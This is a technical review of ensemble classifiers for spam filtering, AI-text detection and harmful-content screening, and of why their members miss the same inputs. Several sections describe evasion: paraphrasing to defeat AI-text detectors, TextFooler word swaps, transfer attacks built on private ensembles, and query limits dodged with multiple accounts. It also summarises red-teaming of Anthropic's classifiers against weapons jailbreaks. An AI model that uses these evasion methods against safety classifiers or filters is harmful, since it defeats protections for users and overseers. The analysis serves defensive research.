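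Shan and colleagues' conclusion that combining the detectors substantially improves performance holds only relative to the weaker detector for each task. Compared with the better detector, averaging raised the detection rate by 4 points on the first task and lowered it by 20 on the second. Using the style features for one task and EditLens for the other would give 91% on both. The average is useful mainly to someone who needs a single score for both tasks. For that purpose, pairing style features with a neural detector has an advantage over pairing two neural detectors. Averaging two versions of EditLens, one built on Llama and one on RoBERTa, gave an AUROC of 0.98 for distinguishing human from edited text but only 0.80 for distinguishing edited from generated text.

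Training may explain some of the difference between the detectors. Shan and colleagues trained the style model on 2,000 texts from their own collection for each of these two tasks, but used EditLens as released. EditLens gives a single score for AI involvement, so a heavily edited text can score the same as a generated one. It classified 99.8% of edited texts as edited when at most a fifth of the text had changed, but only 46.2% when 60% to 80% had changed. The style model classified about 93% correctly in both cases. A neural detector trained to separate edited from generated text might do as well.

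### XGBoost and transformers in a new domain

Detectors often have to work on texts unlike their training data. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained detectors on one of two collections of questions and answers and tested them on both. One collection pairs human answers from five domains with answers from ChatGPT. The other pairs answers from a Reddit forum with answers from Mistral-7B, a smaller language model. The researchers matched human and AI answers by length so that detectors could not succeed just by flagging long answers.

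The feature-based model is XGBoost with more than 60 features. Several of these measure perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model, so XGBoost also relies partly on a neural network. The neural models are RoBERTa, BERT, DistilBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The table gives their AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on | XGBoost | RoBERTa | Other four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT collection | ChatGPT collection | 0.9996 | 0.9994 | 0.991 to 0.997 |
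| Mistral collection | Mistral collection | 0.997 | 0.9998 | 0.953 to 0.998 |
| ChatGPT collection | Mistral collection | 0.863 | 0.974 | 0.876 to 0.960 |
| Mistral collection | ChatGPT collection | 0.904 | 0.966 | 0.889 to 0.932 |

XGBoost matched the best transformer on familiar texts, but its score fell more than those of most transformers on unfamiliar ones. The features mattered more than the type of tree model here too. When trained on the Mistral collection and tested on the other, a random forest with 22 simpler features scored 0.634, while one with the larger set of features scored 0.885, close to XGBoost's 0.904.

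Published average scores limit how many errors of each kind a model can have made, although Baidya and colleagues don't report which texts each model got wrong. When trained on the ChatGPT collection and tested on the Mistral collection, XGBoost and RoBERTa made mostly opposite errors. XGBoost gave human texts an average score of 0.067, so at most 14% of them can have reached the 0.5 threshold for being flagged as AI-written. Since its accuracy was 72.5%, it must have missed at least 41% of the AI-written texts. RoBERTa gave AI-written texts an average score of 0.999, so it can have missed at most 0.2% of them, but it flagged about 40% of the human texts.

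Almost no AI-written text got past both models, because RoBERTa flagged nearly everything that might be AI-written. This result therefore doesn't show that the models complement each other. If both models had thresholds that gave the same false-alarm rate, they might well miss many of the same texts.

This benchmark also includes an attack in which a small language model rewrites AI-generated texts to seem more human. After two rounds of rewriting, the detection rate on texts from the ChatGPT collection fell from 100% to 91% for RoBERTa and from 99.5% to 67.5% for DistilBERT. The published results for this attack cover only the transformers, so we can't tell whether XGBoost would have caught any of the rewritten texts they missed.

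### NeuroStat on attacked text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, tested a combination of two kinds of evidence under attack. Their detector, NeuroStat, runs a text through a small language model (Qwen2, with half a billion parameters) and extracts two things:

- **Token statistics.** For each word piece, NeuroStat records how probable the language model considered it, given the text so far. A small neural network then searches this series for local patterns, such as a sudden run of improbable words.
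- **Hidden states.** These are the numbers that represent each word piece in the model's last layer. NeuroStat combines them in a weighted average, with larger weights for the pieces that help most in telling human from AI-written text.

Another small network uses both branches to make the final decision. NeuroStat only resembles an ensemble of trees and a transformer, because it contains no trees and both of its branches depend on the same language model and tokenizer.

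Li and colleagues trained NeuroStat on 500 pairs of texts, each with a human original and a version that an AI system had polished without trying to evade detection. They then tested it on a new collection of 16,000 pairs, in which one of six large language models had rewritten each human text using one of 36 evasion methods. The methods range from look-alike characters to paraphrase and repeated translation.

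| Detector | Evidence | AUROC on attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Token statistics | 0.464 |
| Binoculars | Token statistics | 0.486 |
| RoBERTa (smaller version) | Trained neural model | 0.479 |
| ImBD | Trained neural model | 0.717 |
| DetectAnyLLM | Trained neural model | 0.771 |
| NeuroStat | Both | 0.834 |

Several of the detectors do no better than guessing, which makes NeuroStat's lead look larger than it is. RoBERTa's score is weak evidence about the attacks, because it also scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on unattacked texts. Baidya and colleagues trained the same model on more than 20,000 texts and got almost perfect scores, so 500 pairs were probably too few to train it. Fast-DetectGPT did score lower on the attacked texts than the 0.78 it scored on unattacked, fully generated text. But it had already scored only 0.57 on AI-polished text, which is closer to what the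 attacked collection contains.

A score below 0.5 can also contain useful information. Two simple detectors in the same comparison use closely related measures, the probability of each word and its rank among the possible words. On attacks that swap synonyms to change a text's statistics, one of them scored 0.306 and the other 0.699. These scores add up to about 1, so the two detectors probably rely on the same signal but interpret it in opposite directions.

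NeuroStat's AUROC is 0.063 higher than that of DetectAnyLLM, the next-best detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, NeuroStat still caught only 57.7% of the attacked texts, compared with 40.5% for DetectAnyLLM. A larger version of NeuroStat, built on a newer language model, had an AUROC of only 0.781, so the size of NeuroStat's lead also depends on the underlying model.

### How much comes from joining the two

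To find out what each part of NeuroStat contributes, Li and colleagues repeated the test with parts removed. The table gives the AUROC for all attacks and for three of the eight categories.

| Version | All attacks | Synonym swaps that change statistics | Repeated translation | Character and encoding edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.749 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.600 |
| Token statistics only | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
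| Both, simply joined | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.667 |
| Full NeuroStat | 0.834 | 0.805 | 0.773 | 0.712 |

The two branches are almost equally good overall, but token statistics did better in four categories and hidden states in the other four. Simply joining them raised the average by about 0.04 compared with either branch alone. Compared with the better branch in each category, the average gain was only about 0.018. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having one branch that still works when an attack weakens the other.

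Character and encoding edits were the worst category for the hidden-state branch and the second worst for the token-statistics branch. A tokenizer that breaks a word into misleading fragments harms both branches because the language model computes its probabilities and its hidden states from the same fragments.

The rest of the gain, from 0.788 to 0.834, comes from a mechanism that adjusts the token-statistics branch according to how uncertain the language model is about the whole text. Li and colleagues don't test this improved branch without the hidden states. It might score well above 0.746 by itself, and then less of NeuroStat's success would be due to combining the branch with the hidden states.

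Another experiment on unattacked text raises a similar doubt. NeuroStat normally trains with two extra objectives, one that makes the network represent texts of the same class similarly and one that penalises overlap between its two branches. Without these objectives, the complete network had an AUROC of 0.886 on polished texts, slightly worse than the 0.899 of a standard classifier that used only hidden states. With them, it reached 0.958. The standard classifier apparently trained without either objective, so some of the complete network's advantage comes from better training rather than from joining the branches.

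The ablations support the claim that combining two kinds of evidence helps under attack, by a few points of AUROC. They don't show how often both branches failed on the same text. Li and colleagues also fixed all 36 evasion methods in advance, so no attacker adjusted a text after seeing NeuroStat's classification.

### A probe paired with a fine-tuned classifier

Anthropic has tested a related pairing in the classifiers that guard its chatbot, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to stop people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines a separate language model, fine-tuned to recognise harmful conversations, with a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on the numbers that Claude computes internally while it reads and writes. The probe adds almost no computation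 because Claude has already produced those numbers.

Cunningham and colleagues found that probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks. The probe's scores were also less correlated with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores were with each other, and the fewest attacks succeeded against the combination of a probe and a fine-tuned classifier. They tuned the combination's weights on the test set, so its advantage is probably somewhat smaller on new attacks.

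In the final system, a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. The system flags a conversation only if both stages do, so the first stage uses a low threshold to limit misses. An earlier version with two fine-tuned classifiers sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. It was the most robust system in the study. But the systems also differed in their underlying models and arrangement, so we can't tell from this result how much the pairing contributed.

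### Clean and attacked text compared

The evidence for different errors is of two kinds, and no study provides both for trees and a transformer:

| Study | Feature-based or simpler member | Evidence on clean text | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamanna and colleagues | Tree models with word counts and facts about the thread | Shared errors counted for every pair | None |
| Shan and colleagues | Logistic regression on style features | Opposite strengths on two tasks | None |
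| Baidya and colleagues | XGBoost on style features and perplexity | Accuracy at home and in a new domain | Transformers only |
| Li and colleagues | Neural network on token statistics | Gain from joining, mixed with training effects | Gain from joining, by type of attack |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Linear probe on internal activations | Low flag rate on ordinary traffic | Less correlated scores and fewer successful attacks |

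The issue reports are good evidence that tree models and transformers can make quite different errors on clean text, at least when the trees have information that the transformers lack. The evidence from attacks favours combining different signals, but those signals all came from neural networks. In the SMS experiment, the one direct test of word-count trees in a mixed ensemble under attack, the trees caught no edited message that the other five models all missed.

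A correction rate measured on clean text may not hold for edited text. LightGBM corrected 56% of RoBERTa's errors partly because it could count words, and misspelling those words would remove that advantage. Misspellings would not change a sentence's position in its thread or its time of posting. A tree model that uses these features may therefore stay useful in an ensemble under attack for longer than one that uses only word counts, though none of these studies tests this.

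## Why some texts defeat every member

On issue reports, four classifiers with quite different inputs all failed on the same sentence about six times as often as independence predicts. Engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, a method for protecting critical systems against programming errors. Several teams wrote the same program separately, and the system followed the majority of the programs' outputs. The method relied on the teams making mistakes on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even teams working in complete isolation tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

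### Difficulty that varies from text to text

The same argument applies to classifiers. One method can produce many possible models. Fine-tuning BERT on the same kind of data, for example, can give a different model for each random start and training sample. The difficulty of a text x, written θ(x), is the share of all these possible models that miss it. The miss rate p of a randomly chosen model is then the average of θ over all harmful texts, written E[θ].

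Now choose two of these models at random. Each misses text x with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful texts gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between texts. (The last step just rearranges the definition of variance, E[θ²] − p².) Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all texts are equally hard. In every other case, two such models will on average miss the same texts more often than independence predicts.

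Suppose that models of some kind miss 5% of the time on nine tenths of spam and 80% of the time on the remaining tenth:

| Texts | Share of spam | One model misses | Both models miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 12.5% | 6.6% |

Independence would predict 1.6%. Almost all of the joint misses come from the hard tenth.

When one model misses a spam message, the message is more likely to be hard for the other models too. Any spam message has a 10% chance of belonging to the hard tenth, but that chance rises to 64% once one model has missed it. The chance that a second model also misses it rises from 12.5% to 53%. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half of the time,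 but both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

So whether the models tend to miss the same messages depends on how much the messages vary in difficulty, not on how difficult they are on average. If every spam message had a 40% chance of getting past each model, the models would be poor but their misses would be independent.

Adding more models of the same kind helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs with independent failures, but when inputs vary in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. Beyond some point, adding voters can even make a majority vote worse. In the spam example, one model misses 12.5% of messages, a majority vote of three misses 9.6% and a majority vote of five misses 9.5%. With more models,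 the rate climbs towards 10%, because most models are wrong about the hard tenth of messages and a bigger vote makes the wrong verdict more certain. The any-flag rule keeps improving, but ten models would still all miss 1.1% of spam, compared with about one message in a billion under independence.

### Two methods with different hard texts

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function. If θA(x) is the difficulty of a text for tree models and θB(x) its difficulty for transformers, then

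P(both miss) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same texts tend to be hard for both kinds of model. It is negative if texts that are hard for one kind tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that each kind has a hard tenth as before, but that the two tenths have no texts in common:

| Texts | Share of spam | Tree model misses | Transformer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
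| Easy for both | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard for trees | 10% | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Hard for transformers | 10% | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |

The pair's joint miss rate is now below the 1.6% that independence would give, but even a small overlap between the two hard tenths would erase this advantage. If the tenths shared 1% of all spam, the overlap expected by chance, the joint miss rate would be 1.6%. If they shared half of their texts, it would be 3.8%.

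The earlier formula with φ applies to two finished models. This one describes the average over all the models that two methods could produce, and it shows where φ comes from. A particular pair may do better or worse than average.

Negative covariance is possible but hard to count on. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) mention two sets of experimental programs for which Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance. It was positive in one and negative in the other, but the review calls the negative case rather contrived. The review concludes that developers have to measure the dependence between failures rather than assume independence.

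Low covariance also doesn't make up for a weak second model. Suppose a tree model has the same 60% chance of missing each spam message. Its misses are then independent of the transformer's, so the pair misses 0.125 × 0.6 = 7.5% of spam. Two transformers with strongly correlated misses would miss less, 6.6%. This is a realistic concern for word-count trees, which caught very little of the edited spam in the SMS tests.

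Littlewood and Miller proved that if an ensemble fails only when every member fails, its members should be divided as evenly as possible among equally good methods. With five members and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1. They found no similarly simple rule for a majority vote among three members, where using different methods can even make the vote worse.

In software engineering, θ is mostly a theoretical quantity, because estimating it would require many separately written versions of the same program. Estimating it for classifiers is much more practical, because one can train 20 copies of each kind of model, varying the random start and the training sample, and count how many copies miss each text. If m of 20 copies miss a text, the share of pairs of copies that both miss it is m(m − 1)/(20 × 19), and the average of this share over all texts estimates E[θ²].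 For two different kinds of model, one multiplies the share of copies of each kind that miss a text, then averages the product over all texts. The texts that most copies of both kinds miss are the shared hard cases.

### Programs written by students and by coding agents

The best-known test of N-version programming is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues describe. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million test inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, majority votes of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably worse than some individual programs.

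*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The program has to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on 15 mostly geometric conditions on a set of radar points. Ron and colleagues made 69 attempts with five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a screening test of 200 inputs and went on to the million-input test.

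At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. Among the 210 possible pairs of those 21 programs, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 came from different coding agents. The main cause was a single geometric mistake. Two of the conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous when the points lie almost in a line.

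Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain comes from one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. They also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. However, 27 of the programs never failed on their own, and any trio with at least two of those could not fail, which accounts for 10,296 of the trios. Voting was good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but it did not help with the mistake that many of them shared.

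### What makes a text hard for every model

A high joint miss rate can have several causes that call for different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause first.

Sometimes every member misses a text because its label is wrong or open to dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* lists the ten multiple-choice questions that the fewest of its 15 language models answered correctly. Five were hard because of the questions themselves: two asked about a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Text classifiers face similar cases. A discount offer from a shop that someone once ordered from is spam to some readers and not to others. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks which essays should count as AI-written if one student uses AI only to correct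 grammar and another writes every sentence but follows an AI-generated outline. To test for this cause, one can mix the jointly missed texts with texts that the members got right, hide the labels and ask several people to label them all again. If people reject the original label much more often for the jointly missed texts, part of the joint failure comes from faults in the test set.

An edit may also remove the evidence itself. This is mainly a problem for detectors of AI-written text, because a paraphrase can preserve a text's meaning while erasing traces of how it was produced. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested a paraphrasing program against several detectors. The AUROC of DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability under a language model with that of slightly altered versions, fell from 0.965 to 0.598. But a fine-tuned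 RoBERTa detector still detected about 92% of the paraphrased texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, down from 100%, so the paraphrases still contained evidence that DetectGPT couldn't use. Training a new model on many edited texts from both classes can help show whether evidence remains. If the new model succeeds, the edit hid the evidence only from the existing members, as happened with look-alike characters, which BERT caught almost perfectly after training on edited messages. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better model might still find evidence.

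Other texts resemble the wrong class before anyone edits them. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written without AI. The average false-alarm rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays. If the detectors had erred independently, no more than three essays would have been flagged by all seven. The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, meaning their wording was easy to predict. A quick test for this kind of difficulty is to compare the unedited versions of the jointly misclassified texts with the rest on a few measures like perplexity.

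But low-perplexity text is hard to classify only for detectors that rely on perplexity, so the same essays may also illustrate a shared shortcut. Models trained on similar data can learn the same convenient cue, whatever their architecture. An operator can test for this by changing the cue while keeping the true label, or by changing the label while keeping the cue. Liang and colleagues did something close to this when they asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary. The share of essays flagged fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, although they now contained AI-written wording. Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for a graduate admissions test. Those detectors separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers, so at least some essays by non-native speakers are not inherently hard to classify. An operator who suspects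 the training data can also retrain one member on a different collection and see whether joint misses become rarer.

Members with different architectures may still receive their input from the same program. Suppose a filter cuts every message to its first 50 words before passing it to the trees and the transformer. A spam message that opens with 50 words of small talk then gets past both, and would get past any other model placed after the filter. Ron and colleagues also gave the coding agents a shared component, a function for comparing numbers that treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Because of that tolerance, two mathematically equivalent ways of checking an angle sometimes gave different answers, and the specification didn't make clear which one to use. To detect a shared component, one can save exactly what each member receives and check whether it contains the decisive words. Moving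 those words to the start of the message and running the models again should show whether the shared component caused the failure.

Finally, the data may change after training. One of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. A filter has the same problem when a new type of scam appears, because none of its members has been trained on examples of it. If this is the cause, joint misses should rise after a particular date or be concentrated in one source. Retraining the members on a small sample of recent messages should then reduce these misses quickly.

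These causes can occur together. The 20 or so unedited spam messages that got past fastText, the LSTM and BERT might include mislabeled texts, harmless-looking promotions and new scams. Someone would have to read them to find out.

### The limit that no combination can beat

Suppose a courier and a group of scammers send the same message: "Your parcel is waiting. Pay the delivery fee at the link below." Out of 1,000 copies, 700 come from the courier and 300 from the scammers. A classifier that receives only the text must give all 1,000 the same label. Flagging them causes 700 errors and passing them causes 300, so no such classifier can make fewer than 300 errors.

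The Bayes error is this minimum, averaged over all texts:

Bayes error = E[min(P(harmful | x), P(harmless | x))]

An ensemble can't get below this minimum error rate because it is just another classifier with the same input. Its verdict depends only on the text, however many members it has and whatever rule combines them. The any-flag rule can stop all 300 scams only if at least one member flags their wording, and it then also falsely flags the 700 genuine messages with the same wording.

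In this example, every good classifier trained to minimize errors will let all 300 scams through. The scams' difficulty θ is therefore 1 for every such method, although nothing is wrong with the models. Better training would make the members' errors more alike here, because it would bring each member closer to the same best possible classification.

A model that receives only a list of features can have a higher minimum error than one that receives the full text, because different texts may produce the same list. Combining models that use different features can therefore reduce the error below the minimum for any one of them. But if every feature comes from the text, the combined error cannot fall below the minimum for the full text. Only information from outside the text can lower that minimum, such as the sender's number or the age of the linked website.

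Nobody can calculate the Bayes error of real messages exactly, because that would require knowing the true probability of every possible text. Identical messages with opposite labels give a rough idea of it, if the labels are correct.

### The dispute over AI-written text

The same kind of limit is at the centre of a debate about whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. If P_H(x) and P_A(x) are the probabilities that a human and an AI system produce text x, then

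TV = ½ · Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text can come from both. As Schnell explains, if human and AI texts are equally common, the best possible detector always picks the likelier source and has an error rate of ½(1 − TV).

Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. Applying this at every false-alarm rate and calculating the area under the resulting curve gives

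AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

Even a small overlap between human and AI writing matters when false alarms must be rare. For a detector to catch 90% of AI-written essays while accusing only 1% of honest students, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI-written essays must be at least 0.89.

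The formula is undisputed, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as language models get better at imitating people. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with estimates for GPT-2, where larger versions came closer to human text, and with small artificial languages for which they could calculate TV exactly. They acknowledge that TV is extremely difficult to measure for real text.

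The bound also means that a detector's AUROC sets a minimum for TV. The XGBoost detector of Baidya and colleagues reached 0.9996 on ChatGPT's answers to questions, which requires a TV of at least about 0.97. Human and machine text therefore overlapped very little in that collection, at least before anyone tried to disguise the text, so the theoretical limit can't explain most of the errors that detectors make on text of that kind.

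Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to go on. A social media account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. Suppose some turn of phrase appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's, and that posts are otherwise indistinguishable. TV is then 0.1, and the best verdict based on one post is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 independent posts, it is wrong about 16% of the time, and with 400, about 2%. In general, Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of texts needed at the order of

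(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − AUROC))

so halving TV roughly quadruples it. Detection becomes possible for any TV above zero, given enough text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, likewise regards the impossibility result as too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the texts.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Paraphrasing brings the two distributions closer together, while collecting more text makes better use of whatever difference remains. A longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it may not bring the error rate down to zero. The reply also doesn't help much when a teacher has only one short essay.

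Running five detectors on an essay may use its evidence more fully than running one, but the essay still contains the same amount of evidence. Five essays by the same student would help much more, provided the student wrote them all in the same way.

### Shared errors among language models

Recent experiments show that the errors of question-answering language models can cluster strongly on particular items. These results are only an analogy for text classifiers, because classifiers have two possible verdicts and usually train on a single task.

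*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. The same pattern appeared in a comparison of 349 models. Two excellent models from different developers therefore may not have different weaknesses.

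However, Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong on the same question. A spam filter has only one possible wrong answer for each message, so two filters that both get a message wrong always agree. Their result therefore doesn't show whether accurate text classifiers miss the same texts unusually often.

On the Colombian law questions, the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This helps explain why the vote of all 15 models did worse than the best model alone. Another reason is that all models' votes counted equally, even though the worst model answered only 57.7% of the questions correctly. The combined vote was still about ten percentage points more accurate than the average member, and most of its errors were on questions that some of the models answered correctly.

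Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, come closest to measuring difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, with about 350 answers per model to each question. They then split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varies between answers.

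The remainders were practically uncorrelated, so repeated answers to a given question behaved like independent draws. But across questions, the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors. Eckhardt and Lee's model has the same pattern, with failures that are independent on any one input but not across inputs. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7%, and Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that those 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Drawing the answers from different models would raise that number to about 1.65.

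Label errors explained little of the models' shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited the answer key and marked the answers to 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only 5.3%. A bias common to all 15 models explained more. They overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which accounted for 17% of the shared error in a typical model. The cause of the rest is unknown, but it could be similar training text or the questions themselves.

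Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. These were fairly small models answering without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models.

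## Attackers who target the whole ensemble, and ways to reduce joint failure

A model that handles edits made to fool another model very well can still do very badly on edits made to fool it. In tests of the word-substitution attack TextFooler, BERT classified 90.9% of unedited film reviews correctly. After the attack edited the reviews to fool a CNN, BERT still got 90.2% right. When the attack searched for edits that would fool BERT, its accuracy fell to 13.6%.

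The 90.2% and 84.9% are the accuracies of BERT and an LSTM on the edited texts, but Chai and colleagues cite them as the shares of edited texts that fooled each network. At most about 10% of the edits transferred to BERT and 15% to the LSTM, so the claim that an ensemble of these three networks would give very little extra protection doesn't hold. A majority vote would have classified at least 75% of the edited reviews correctly, though only against an attacker who never tried the edits on the LSTM or BERT.

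### What an adaptive attacker has to find

An adaptive attacker needs only one edit that gets past the ensemble's combination rule. Suppose a spam message has 1,000 possible rewrites that keep its meaning. Of these, 100 get past the tree model, 50 get past the transformer, and 5 get past both. Any one of those five defeats the any-flag rule, even though only 5% of the rewrites that fool the tree model also fool the transformer. Under the consensus rule, any of the 145 rewrites that get past at least one model would succeed.

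An attack can therefore succeed on every message even when the transfer rate is low. The any-flag rule stops the attacker completely only on messages for which no rewrite gets past both members. This happens when any edit that lowers one member's score raises the other's. For example, look-alike letters lower a word-count model's score but would raise the score of a model that counts words with mixed alphabets.

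Members can use different evidence without any such conflict. An attacker can misspell words to fool a word-count model and restructure sentences to fool one that uses sentence lengths. Fooling both is still harder than fooling one, because each further change makes the message harder to read or moves it away from its original meaning. However, a single paraphrase may fool both models.

### Repeated attempts

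If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts will pass is 64%. Reducing p to 0.5% lowers that chance to 22%. A miss rate that looks small in a test can therefore give a persistent attacker a good chance of success, and a spammer who finds one version that works can send it to thousands of people.

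Attempts on the same message are rarely independent. Suppose that one message in ten has a weakness that lets each attempt through with probability 20%, while the other nine never get through. The average is still 2%, but repetition helps much less:

| Attempts | Independent attempts | One message in ten is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% |

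This kind of correlation helps the defender, at least until the attacker switches to a different message. But the attacker gains by learning from failed attempts. If exactly 2 of 100 rewrites pass and the attacker never repeats one, there is a 75% chance that at least one of fifty attempts passes. An attacker who sees scores can do better still by keeping each change that lowers the score.

Query limits reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to attack BERT on film-review snippets of about 20 words, and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words, so a limit of 50 would have stopped the typical attack. TextFooler also needs the classifier's scores, which a filter can hide. But an attacker with twenty accounts and five attempts on each has 100 attempts, and the independent success rate is then 87%. A limit also does nothing against someone who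 tests edits on a private copy or a similar model, submits only the finished text, and relies on the edits transferring to the real filter.

### Transfer between text classifiers

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that tokenization matters most for transfer. They compared 63 neural classifiers on news topics and film reviews. For each model, they used synonym replacement to attack 1,000 texts, then tried 500 of the successful edits on the other models.

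They first measured transfer between two copies of a model that differed only in their random start. They then changed one design choice at a time and recorded how far transfer fell below that baseline. The table gives the fall in percentage points for two ways of searching for synonyms. A greedy search picks the most damaging replacements one by one, while a genetic algorithm recombines promising edits.

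| What differs between the models | News, greedy | News, genetic | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word representations | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenization ranks first in every column, but the size of its effect depends on the attack. A different tokenizer reduced transfer by almost 30 points under the greedy search but by only 3 to 5 under the genetic search. Choosing members with different tokenizers is reasonable, but it may help very little.

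Edits also transferred better in one direction than the other. On news texts under the greedy attack, edits made against LSTMs fooled BERT and its relatives 19.0% of the time, while edits made against BERT and its relatives fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Testing an ensemble only on edits made against its LSTM would therefore make it look safer than testing it on edits made against BERT.

An attacker can also build a private ensemble. Yuan and colleagues averaged the outputs of a few models and attacked the average, and the resulting edits transferred clearly better than edits made against single models. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) cites earlier work's explanation that an ensemble is more likely than a single model to share decision boundaries with the target. Yuan and colleagues derived general word-replacement rules from their ensemble-based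 edits, and they print three altered news items that fooled all 63 models. In one, "President" Bush becomes "Chairman" Bush, which arguably changes the meaning.

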